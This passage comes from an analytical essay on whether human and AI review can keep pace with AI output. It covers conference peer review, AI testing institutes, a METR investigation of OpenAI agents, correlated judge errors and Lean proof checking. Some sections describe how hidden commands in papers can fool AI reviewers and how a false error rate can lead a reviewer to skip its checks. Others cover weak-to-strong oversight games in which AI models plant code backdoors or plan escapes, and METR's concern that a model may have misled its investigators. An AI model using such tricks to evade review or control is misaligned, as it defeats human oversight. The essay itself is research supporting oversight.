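These are upper limits, and the real numbers may be much lower. But an organisation that wants to be sure of having no more than 1,000 faulty items needs 3,000 clean checks when it produces a million items and 300,000 when it produces a hundred million, so its review load grows as fast as its output. Sampling keeps the load constant only if people accept more faults as output grows. That may be reasonable for typing errors in letters, which do no more harm per customer when there are more customers, but it is much harder to accept for errors that could kill someone.

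Random sampling is weakest when a single item could cause a catastrophe. If there is one such item among a million, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of including it. Among a hundred million, the same sample has a 0.003% chance. To have a 95% chance of finding the item, reviewers would have to check 95% of the output. Even if a million items included 100 catastrophic ones, a sample of 3,000 would miss them all about three-quarters of the time.

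To catch rare but serious failures, an organisation needs some idea of where they are likely to occur. It might require a person to approve every action that moves a large sum of money or changes a safety system, even if those actions rarely go wrong. This works only if the rule identifies all such actions and there are few enough of them to review properly. Reviewing a random sample of the remaining actions can show whether the rule often misses ones it should catch, but it can't show that the rule never does.

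## Adding reviewers, red-teamers and auditors

Organisations can use triage and sampling to make the most of the reviewers they have, but they can also recruit more, sometimes quickly. AAAI-26, a conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received nearly 29,000 papers, about double the year before. Its programme committee, the volunteers who review the papers, tripled to 28,000 people, as Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* Papers per committee member therefore fell by about a third.

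### Recruiting reviewers from submitters

The organisers found many of these people among the authors. AAAI told all authors to expect to join the reviewer pool unless extenuating circumstances prevented it, and vetted them by research experience.

This method can keep up with any number of papers. Let a be the number of different authors per paper, f the share of them who are qualified and willing to review, k the number of reviews each of those people does, and r the number of reviews a paper needs. There are enough reviewers if:

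a × f × k ≥ r

AAAI-26 had about 75,000 authors, or 2.6 per paper, and each paper needed two human reviews in the first round. If each reviewer does three reviews, 26% of the authors have to review. At these ratios, the share is the same whether the conference gets 3,000 papers or 30,000.

The condition can still fail if the same people start writing more papers. In the preprint study by Kusumegi and colleagues, some groups of authors produced 89% more papers after adopting language models. If all authors increased their output that much, there would be only 1.4 different authors per paper, and 49% of them would have to review. The share of authors qualified to review could also fall if AI helps many newcomers submit papers in fields they don't know well.

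AAAI may also be unable to repeat some of its gain. Once the organisers have asked every author to review, they can't triple the committee again unless far more authors submit papers or agree to review.

Other organisations could copy the idea where submitters have the right skills. An open-source project might ask each regular contributor to review one change for every change they submit. An ombudsman can't ask people with complaints to judge each other's cases, and a regulator that wants an independent view of an AI model can't get one from the company that built the model.

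The work of running the conference was harder to share out. Jenkins and Taylor (2026), who chaired the AAAI-26 programme, report in *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* that authors sent the same questions thousands of times. Colleagues had to build new software during the process because existing tools couldn't handle the volume. Jenkins and Taylor feared that one small problem could set off others until the process became unmanageable, but this never happened. They conclude that large AI conferences now need paid staff as well as volunteers.

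### How good the extra reviewers are

Jenkins and Taylor write that the committee gave all of the nearly 26,000 submitted papers at least two human reviews, and those in the second round at least three. Verma gives a lower count of 22,977, which excludes papers the organisers removed for breaking the submission rules.

Reviewing still showed signs of strain. Under AAAI's instructions, reviewers had about three weeks for the first round, from 12 August to 1 September. One senior committee member posted under *#aaai2026* that 9 of 36 reviews were still missing about 12 hours before the deadline. This covers only one person's share of the papers, and late reviews aren't necessarily bad.

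Verma also cites a survey in which more than half of researchers said they had used AI tools while reviewing. Some of the work that conferences count as human reviewing may therefore be done by AI. AAAI-26 ran a trial of AI reviews, which participants compared with human ones, but the comparison doesn't separate new reviewers from experienced ones. A better test would give both groups the same papers with planted errors.

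Adding reviewers can catch more errors even if the new reviewers are weaker. In an invented example, an experienced reviewer catches 70% of serious errors and a new one catches 50%. If two new reviewers check a paper independently, the chance that both miss an error is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so together they catch 75%. The benefit is smaller if they tend to miss the same errors, as people with the same gap in their training probably would.

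### Government testers

People who can test the most advanced AI models are much harder to recruit. They may need to know how to attack a computer network or which chemistry is dangerous, and AI companies compete to hire them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the UK's science and technology department, DSIT. If those tests took place between the institute's start in November 2023 and March 2026, they average just over one model a month. AISI tested more systems in 2025 than in any previous year.

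Its US counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), gets $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts this at about an eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million covers 33 people and leaves nothing for computing.

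The US centre has also been losing people. The government hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now runs it as acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its test results, so outsiders can't easily tell how much testing it still does.

In October, the British government announced another £120 million ($161 million) for AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This would triple the institute's budget if spent in one year, or raise it by about half if spread over four. But AISI pays less than private companies, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, warn against overstretching its technical staff with too many other roles.

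Testers can save time by automating repetitive work. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, instead of building their own. The US centre works with private companies such as Scale, which in October published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) to help government agencies judge the risk from AI models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Once experts have written a benchmark, other people can run it on each new model with little extra work. Experts still have to interpret surprising results and write harder questions when the old ones become too easy.

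Automated tests can also be expensive. AISI has warned that tests with a small computing budget may understate how dangerous a model is in cybersecurity, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Some of the new money may therefore go on computing rather than people.

Testers also don't set their own deadlines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that, under a US executive order of June 2026, participating developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners.

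An institute with a fixed testing window can estimate how many teams it needs. The average number of models in testing at once equals the number that arrive per month multiplied by the months each one stays. If three models arrive a month and each stays for a month, the average is three. But if they arrive at random, more than three are in testing 35% of the time. An institute with three teams would then have to test some models less thoroughly, and the shortage would be worse if competing companies released models in the same week.

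An institute that depends on goodwill for access to models can suddenly lose much of its useful capacity, even if no one resigns. AISI has no legal power to demand access. In September 2026 the White House asked US companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its early access back after 17 days, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write.

### The workload of one investigation

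An investigation in summer 2026 involved far more material than people could read. It examined a July security incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

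They had more than 70,000 messages and files, which they pieced together from 1.2 million database entries. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Most transcripts were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

Three people who work ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours. About 63,000 of the items were ordinary messages, and spending ten seconds on each would take 175 of those hours. If the average transcript had two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read it. All 1,300 transcripts would take 130,000 hours, or about 70 years of full-time work. These assumptions are rough, but even a hundred more investigators couldn't have read everything in six days.

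The investigators instead gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which picked out a small number of passages for people to check. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. That is 4% of the US testing centre's annual funding. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. At two minutes a page, reading a thousand pages would take 33 hours, nearly a fifth of the investigators' time on site.

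The analysis contained errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Some of the agents in the incident had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR couldn't rule out that the model misled the investigators. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done the investigation in the time available without AI.

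Sampling worked well for one question, which was how complete the investigators' records were. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 is enough for this because, if all 100 can be traced, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% missing.

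Other gaps came from limits on the investigation's scope and access rather than from a lack of reading time, so more investigators wouldn't have helped. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators didn't examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the agents' behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. They couldn't run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. The original plan allowed only two days on site, and the first two visits covered about 285 transcripts. OpenAI supplied most of the rest for the third visit, after METR had pointed out gaps.

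METR wants such investigations to become routine. It had already documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies, and it wants independent researchers to investigate, or at least review, the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If 36 incidents each took three people six days, the total would be 648 person-days, or about three people working full-time for a year. That workload is manageable, but it excludes the time to write reports, and going much deeper than METR could in six days would multiply it.

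### Whether new rules come with evaluators

Governments can require tests much faster than they can find people to run them. The US executive order assigns a small group of national security agencies to develop classified tests and decide which models are advanced enough for early government access. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That makes it hard for anyone outside government to estimate how many testers the plan needs.

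The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have technical staff, secure buildings and contracts with the Defense Department, so they could probably start sooner than a new agency. But their staff have other work, so the proposal would mostly move capacity from one job to another unless the government pays for more people.

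Congress may give the US centre a more secure future. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House Science panel advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill, so the centre could gain new duties years before it has the staff to carry them out.

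Private firms could fill part of the gap. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI companies' safety claims rest on their own tests or on assessors they choose. It proposes a body to accredit and fund independent assessors. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest something similar for Britain, where AISI would help set the requirements and the national accreditation service would certify firms that meet them. They estimate that the British industry has 12,500 jobs, but probably only a small share of those workers can test the most advanced models. Accreditation would help buyers find those workers, but it wouldn't train more of them.

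The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has the same weakness of requiring trained people without supplying them. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and member states must give their regulators enough expert staff. The Act does limit the need for outside auditors, because it lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

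The European Commission's AI Office can appoint independent experts to test general-purpose models on its behalf. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, but that number included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. *The oversight paradox*, published by the World Economic Forum, argues that the office has to draw much of its expertise from the companies it regulates. Outside experts could give the office more hours of testing, but many will have worked for those companies or hope to.

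### Training makes an overload worse at first

AAAI could triple its committee in a year because universities had already spent years training the new members. An organisation that has to train its own reviewers gets help more slowly. The contractors who took over analysis for the National Vulnerability Database in May 2024 weren't fully trained until November.

New reviewers also take up experienced reviewers' time. Suppose an office has ten reviewers who each work 25 hours a week, and a weekly load of 225 hours that grows 30% a year. Its utilisation is 90%, and without hiring, the load reaches capacity after 21 weeks.

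The office hires three people at once. Each needs six months of training, which takes five hours a week of an experienced reviewer's time. Capacity drops from 250 hours a week to 235, and the workload reaches that level after nine weeks. By the time the trainees are ready, the office has a backlog of about 180 hours. Capacity then rises to 325 hours a week, and the office clears the backlog in less than three weeks. If it had hired five people instead, the workload would have filled its remaining capacity from the first day of training.

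To avoid any backlog, this office would have to hire its three reviewers when utilisation reached 82%. If it forgot to count the trainers' time, it would wait until 88%. Small groups of trainees are therefore safer than one large group when an office is already busy.

### Whether AI weakens reviewers' skills

Reviewers may also need to keep training after they qualify. *The oversight paradox* argues that people keep the skills they need for oversight by doing the work, and that AI takes this practice away. For example, a lawyer who spends two years checking AI-drafted contracts may get worse at noticing that an important clause is missing. Oversight capacity could then shrink even if the number of reviewers stays the same.

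The article's main evidence comes from flight simulators. When an automated system missed a problem or gave a wrong prompt, professional pilots failed to act on the problem or followed the prompt in about 55% of cases, even when they had the information they needed to notice the system's mistake. But the pilots may have had the skills and trusted the system too much, so this is better evidence for automation bias than for skill loss.

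In a more direct test, published in 2025 in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors in Poland who used AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the doctors started using it regularly. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This fits the idea that the doctors had come to depend on the AI. However, the study wasn't a randomised trial, and the number of colonoscopies rose a lot over the same period, so a heavier workload might explain part of the fall.

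*The oversight paradox* recommends that people who work with AI regularly practise without it, as pilots do. If practice took a tenth of everyone's time, an office's utilisation would rise from 85% to 94%. With one reviewer and the simplest kind of queue, the average wait would triple, from 5.7 review times to 17. Practice adds less delay if people practise on real work that the office needs anyway. A planted-error test can double as practice if reviewers find out afterwards what they missed.

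In some areas, people can't judge AI answers even with full practice, so hiring more reviewers doesn't help. According to the same article, experts with doctorates answer about 65% of the questions correctly on GPQA, a test of advanced science, while the leading AI model in 2026 scores about 94%.

### Sharing reviewers between queues

Organisations can also shorten waits without hiring anyone, by letting teams share their work. Suppose two reviewers each have a separate queue of the simplest kind and a utilisation of 90%. An item waits 9 review times on average before its review starts. If the two share one queue, the average wait is:

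W = S × u² / (1 − u²)

As before, S is the average review time and u is the utilisation. At 90% utilisation, u² is 0.81, so the wait is 0.81 divided by 0.19, or about 4.3 review times.

Most of the improvement comes from having two reviewers take items from the front of the shared queue, which makes it move twice as fast as a queue with one reviewer. Items are also slightly less likely to have to wait, because both reviewers are busy for 85% of arrivals, while a reviewer with a separate queue is busy for 90%.

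Sharing a queue reduces the wait by as much as cutting each separate queue's utilisation from 90% to 81%, which would require 11% more capacity if the office did it by hiring. The wait keeps falling as more reviewers join the shared queue, though each one reduces it by less.

| Reviewers sharing one queue at 90% utilisation | Average wait, in review times |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 |
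| 10 | 0.7 |

These figures assume that every reviewer can handle every item equally well. Cross-training might make this true for two teams with similar work, but it first takes time from both. Sharing reviewers can also cause delays if one team does quick checks and the other does long audits, because a check that used to take minutes may have to wait for several audits to finish. The office can avoid this by keeping one reviewer free for short items.

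Sharing reduces the total load only if it stops people from doing the same job twice, as the two US agencies did at least 21,000 times with software flaws. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up institutes similar to AISI. If two institutes would otherwise each spend 1,000 hours on the same test of the same model, one could run it and the other could spend 100 hours checking the method and results, which would save 900 hours. Companies and governments would have to let the institutes share what they find, and the September dispute over access suggests that they won't always do so.

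## Using AI and automatic proof checking to review AI output

An AI reviewer can read as fast as an AI author can write, so it could help clear a backlog of AI output that people can't clear alone. People usually still have to read the AI reviewer's findings and deal with the faults it misses, so the backlog shrinks only if this takes less time than reviewing everything by hand.

### When AI help relieves an overloaded queue

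Bartolucci and Vivo turn this into a condition on the average human time per item. Adapted to review, it is:

r + p × R < Tₘ

Here r is the time a person spends checking the AI reviewer's work on an item, p is the chance that a fault is still missed and comes back later, R is the average human time needed to fix it, and Tₘ is the human time needed to handle the item entirely by hand. The condition doesn't include the AI system's speed.

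Suppose an office has 150 items to review each week and 120 reviewer-hours. Reviewing an item by hand takes an hour, so the office is 30 hours short each week. With an AI reviewer, a person spends 0.4 hours checking each item, and one item in ten later needs three hours of rework. The average is 0.4 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.7 hours, which saves 0.3 hours per item. To close the 30-hour gap, the office has to send at least 100 of the 150 items, or two-thirds, through the AI reviewer. A cautious trial on a third of the items would save only 15 hours, so the backlog would keep growing, and the manager might wrongly conclude that the AI reviewer didn't help.

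The result depends heavily on how long the rework takes.

| Rework per escaped fault | Human time per item with AI | Weekly load if every item takes the AI route | Effect on the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0.7 hours | 105 hours | The office can keep up |
| 4 hours | 0.8 hours | 120 hours | The load exactly equals capacity |
| 5 hours | 0.9 hours | 135 hours | The backlog grows half as fast as before |
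| 6 hours | 1.0 hours | 150 hours | No relief |

Hurried checking can cancel the gain. If people check each item for 0.2 hours instead of 0.4 and twice as many faults escape, the average time per item in the three-hour case rises from 0.7 hours to 0.8. The office saves 12 minutes of checking per item but adds an average of 18 minutes of rework.

Even in the three-hour case, the relief is temporary. The office could handle about 171 items a week instead of 120, but if its 150 weekly items grow by 30% a year, it will reach the new limit in six months. The condition also covers only the workload, and waits can still get longer when the work becomes less predictable. Faults that nobody discovers cause no rework, so an AI reviewer that missed serious faults could easily meet the condition. The office also needs to know how good the reviewer is.

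### AI reviews against paid experts

In October 2026, AI reviews of research papers beat those of well-paid experts in almost every comparison. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used 124 papers that academics had submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts for feedback on drafts. The experts had written 134 reviews, and 65 of the 74 academics who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high in quality. King and Worthington then had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers. In one version, the model had only the instructions given to the human reviewers, and in another it had a purpose-written prompt and could search the web.

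OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the two reviews of each paper without being told which was which. It made every comparison twice, with the reviews in opposite orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. The AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons, and the other two had no consistent winner, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). GPT-5.5 also ranked the reviews in seven areas, such as methods and communication, and placed the AI reviews well ahead in each.

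Three former journal editors, who each compared ten pairs of reviews without knowing that AI was involved, also chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, which suggests that the AI judge's preference was not simply a bias toward AI writing. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews still came out ahead when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length, and when they rewrote the human reviews in an AI style. The AI reviews were also more accurate. When checked against the papers, 5.5% of their assessments were wrong (57 of 1,039), compared with 15.9% of those in the human reviews (152 of 956).

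Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, lists several objections. Nearly all the papers were quantitative, an AI model produced the dimensions for comparing the reviews, and the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. The editors also hadn't read the papers, so they could judge how useful a review looked but were unlikely to notice a serious error that it missed. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that GPT-5.5, which was given the full papers in a later check, still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs.

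The study's main gap for oversight is that it didn't measure what share of each paper's faults the reviews found. A review can be detailed, helpful and 95% accurate and still miss the one mistake that invalidates the result. The rapidPeer reviewers were also told to help authors improve their drafts, and not to focus on whether a paper met a journal's standard. Turner therefore accepts the study's result as it applies to feedback, but wants an accountable editor to decide what to publish.

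Other comparisons are closer. Dolan describes two of them. At the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 papers. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews of 40 papers higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria. In *CMU Paper Reviewer*, scientists judged each point in a review separately, and OpenAI's older GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. King and Worthington's figure may be higher largely because they tested newer models, but the studies also used different papers and measured different things.

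### The AI reviews at AAAI-26

AAAI-26, the conference that tripled its committee, also tried AI reviews on a much larger scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. It examined each paper in five stages, covering story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

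The AI reviews were clearly labelled, gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors and dwelt more on minor issues. The survey was voluntary, and authors were more enthusiastic than committee members.

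Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on planted errors, using an AI model to insert 783 faults into papers from the previous year's conference. The full system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single simple prompt. It did best on correctness (76%) and worst on significance (45%), where a planted fault might be an exaggerated claim about a paper's importance. The stage that looked specifically for significance faults caught 53% of them, so the system dropped some of that stage's findings when it combined the stages into one review. Another AI model judged whether each review had caught the fault. No people took the same test, so the results don't show how the system compares with human reviewers.

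Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. This suggests that the two kinds of reviewer work well together, but a conference that uses both saves no human time. If three people each spend ten minutes reading the AI review of every paper, that adds about 11,500 hours of work. Some respondents complained that the reviews were too long. Only 14% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

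### How AI reviewers can be fooled

Nobody in these comparisons was trying to trick the AI reviewer. Ananya (2026) warns in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that such tools are a poor defence against anyone who tries to trick them. For example, an author can put a command to the AI reviewer in a paper as text that human readers won't see.

Deception can also be much simpler than a hidden command. When Lijo misled the AI reviewer about the error rate, it skipped most of its checks. As the stated error rate fell, the reviewer tended to switch from checking everything to checking nothing, near the point where the costs in its instructions made checking no longer worthwhile. An AI author that describes its work as thoroughly tested might therefore lead a reviewer to skip much of its checking, though Lijo supplied the false rate directly rather than through an author's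 description.

Authors can also learn what earns a good review from an AI. Some respondents at AAAI-26 feared that people would write papers to get such reviews instead of doing better science. King and Worthington suggest that journals publish an official review prompt, which authors would use to improve their papers before submission. Turner adds that the editor could then run a second AI review with a private prompt. That makes it harder to tailor a paper to the final check, but the two reviews may still share weaknesses if they come from the same model.

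### Faster decisions without better reviews

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI reviewers affected the review process, using 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects. It compares the period before AI reviewers with a second period, when projects used language models that only commented on the code, and a third, when they used agents that could also look up context and run tools.

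In projects that moved quickly to AI agents, the time to a decision fell from 10.4 days per thousand lines of code to 5.9. In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, it fell from 8.5 to 6.0. Projects that had relied heavily on the simpler reviewers from early on saw no significant change. When an AI model joined a review that a person had started, people wrote a median of four comments, compared with two in reviews without AI.

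When an agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents usually inspected the change, and a person then added one short comment. In one case, an agent summarised a bug fix and the human reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." The project then merged the change. This counts as human review in the project's records, although the reviewer had confirmed very little.

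Zhong and colleagues found no matching gain in quality. They looked for six warning signs, such as very large changes or missing descriptions. Between 69% and 76% of pull requests reviewed only by people had at least one, compared with 78% to 94% when AI took part. Most of the difference came from one sign, which was an author having the same reviewer for at least half of their pull requests. A project that uses one AI reviewer for everything will always show this sign, however good the reviews are. The study found that decisions got faster, but it can't show whether reviewers caught more or fewer faults, because it didn't count the bugs that got through and projects may have sent different kinds of changes to AI.

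AI agents already do much of the code review in projects that use them regularly. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) looked at 300 such projects on GitHub and found that agents reviewing human-written code accounted for 55% of the review conversations attached to particular lines of code, while people reviewing agent-written code accounted for only 2%.

### Errors that author and reviewer share

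An AI reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the AI author. Suppose an AI author answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and the AI reviewer would also get 100 of them wrong. If their errors are independent, the reviewer misses about 10 of the author's 100 wrong answers. If they tend to fail on the same questions, it misses far more.

Let e be the error rate of both systems and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The chance that the reviewer is wrong on a question the author got wrong is:

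e + ρ(1 − e)

With a correlation of 0.56, the reviewer's chance of missing a wrong answer is 0.1 + 0.56 × 0.9, or about 60%. It then misses about 60 of the 100 wrong answers instead of 10, even though its overall accuracy is still 90%.

The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), who asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The models came from three different companies, so using one company's model to review another's output may not help much.

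Hossain and colleagues also calculate how many independent judges a group is equivalent to. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The three leading models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, and ten judges based on smaller models were equivalent to 3.5. Agreement among all ten therefore provides much less evidence than agreement among ten independent judges would.

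Other studies support this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of AI judge and found that both made mistakes in the same places, even when the language models used more effort. But that study couldn't rule out that the human graders followed unwritten conventions, so some of the shared "errors" may be disagreements about the standard.

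These experiments measured judges, and the correlation between an author's errors and a reviewer's in ordinary work could be higher or lower. An organisation can measure this correlation in its own work by checking what share of the AI author's real mistakes the reviewer catches. Planted mistakes don't reveal it, because they don't come from the author's own weaknesses.

### Who checks the AI reviewer

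People have to check what the AI reviewer flags and find out what it misses. Suppose an organisation produces 10,000 items a month, of which 100 are faulty. Its AI reviewer catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the good items, which is 495. Checking the 575 flagged items at half an hour each takes people about 290 hours, compared with 5,000 hours to review everything by hand.

Cutting the review load by a factor of 17 is a large saving, but the number of flagged items still grows with output. If output doubles every year, the load returns to its original level in about four years. Reviewers would also find that 86% of the flagged items were fine, so they might start to dismiss the warnings.

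The number of points in an AI review also affects how long a person needs to check it. In *CMU Paper Reviewer*, one tool made an average of 4.7 points per paper, of which 95.5% were sound. Another made 18.6, of which 57.6% were sound. If a person needs five minutes to judge each point, the first review takes 24 minutes to check and the second takes 93. The second contains more than twice as many sound points, but the person also has to weed out about eight unsound ones. An office short of reviewers might reasonably prefer the shorter review, while one that checks a few very dangerous items might prefer the longer.

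The organisation needs people to check random samples of the items that the AI reviewer passes. At half an hour each, the 352 clean checks in Lijo's example would take 176 hours. The 3,000 needed to support an error rate below 0.1% would take 1,500 hours, the same as five months of checking flagged items. The organisation would have to repeat the checks after each significant change to the model.

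AI can also help with this testing if people check part of it. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. In some of their tests, 100 human-labelled examples were enough to choose between ways of combining the judges' votes. At AAAI-26, people inspected results from an initial 30% of the papers before the system finished the rest, and later checked reviews for problems such as revealing an author's identity.

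### Weaker systems that oversee stronger ones

If the newest AI system is too capable for people to check, an older system they trust might check it for them. Engels, Baek and colleagues tested this idea in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) with games between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to escape it. They measured skill with Elo, a rating system from chess. In an evenly balanced game, a player rated 400 points below the opponent wins about one time in eleven.

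Engels and colleagues had AI models play four games against each other and fitted lines relating success to general ability. They used those lines to calculate the Guard's chance of success against a system 400 points stronger.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two opposing debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
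| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate did best because more capable judges got better at finding the truth, while more capable debaters didn't get better at misleading them. But debate relies on the debaters opposing each other, and two advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

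The calculation allows for oversight in several steps. A trusted system checks one that is slightly stronger, which then becomes the trusted system for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If the rules favour neither side, splitting a 400-point gap into two steps of 200 lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%. If the rules give the Guard an advantage worth 600 points, the same split raises it from 76% to 83%. Adding steps therefore helps only if each check favours the overseer.

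The games are far simpler than real oversight. In Wargames, the models described how they would escape, and another model decided whether the plan worked. The planted faults in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people, and stronger models weren't better at hiding them. Stronger models won more often because they wrote working faults more often. The low percentages are best read as a reason not to assume that a weaker checker can keep up, and they don't measure the failure rate of any real system.

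Newer results suggest a more limited use for weaker systems. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between the errors of leading models and those of smaller ones. Adding five small models to a group of six leading ones made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But it raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and the best three models alone reached 93.3%. No opponent was trying to fool the judges in these tests. METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents came closer to that situation, and its AI investigators tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying.

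### Proofs that a computer can check

A mechanical check avoids much of this trouble because it follows fixed rules and can run on every item without using a reviewer's time. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) gives a simple model of the difference. Suppose people can review 100 code changes a week, one change in ten is faulty, and reviewers catch 80% of the faults in what they read.

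| Changes per week | Faulty changes | Escaped with human review | Escaped with a mechanical check that catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 200 | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| 400 | 40 | 32 | 4 |

Once people reach their limit, each extra change adds five times as many escaped faults as before, because nobody reads it. This threshold is milder than the one in the German hospitals because faults keep rising at a steady rate beyond it. The mechanical check has no such limit, but the number of faults it misses still grows with output. Gholinejad's model illustrates the argument with assumed numbers, not measurements.

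Formal mathematics offers the clearest way around the limits of human review. Lean is a language for writing proofs, and a small program checks that every step in them follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The check doesn't depend on understanding the idea behind the proof or trusting whoever wrote it, so the program can check the work of a far more capable system, which the weaker AI overseers struggled to do.

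On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 47,000 hours to read it, or 25 years of full-time work. The communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct on 21 November, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

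People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. For the Riemann hypothesis this is manageable, because the statement is short and rests on standard definitions that many mathematicians have examined. People also have to check that the proof doesn't assume anything extra and that the checking program works. Lean can list the assumptions a proof uses, and using several separately written checkers can guard against a bug in one checker. Even after a proof passes these checks, people still have to work out why the theorem is true.

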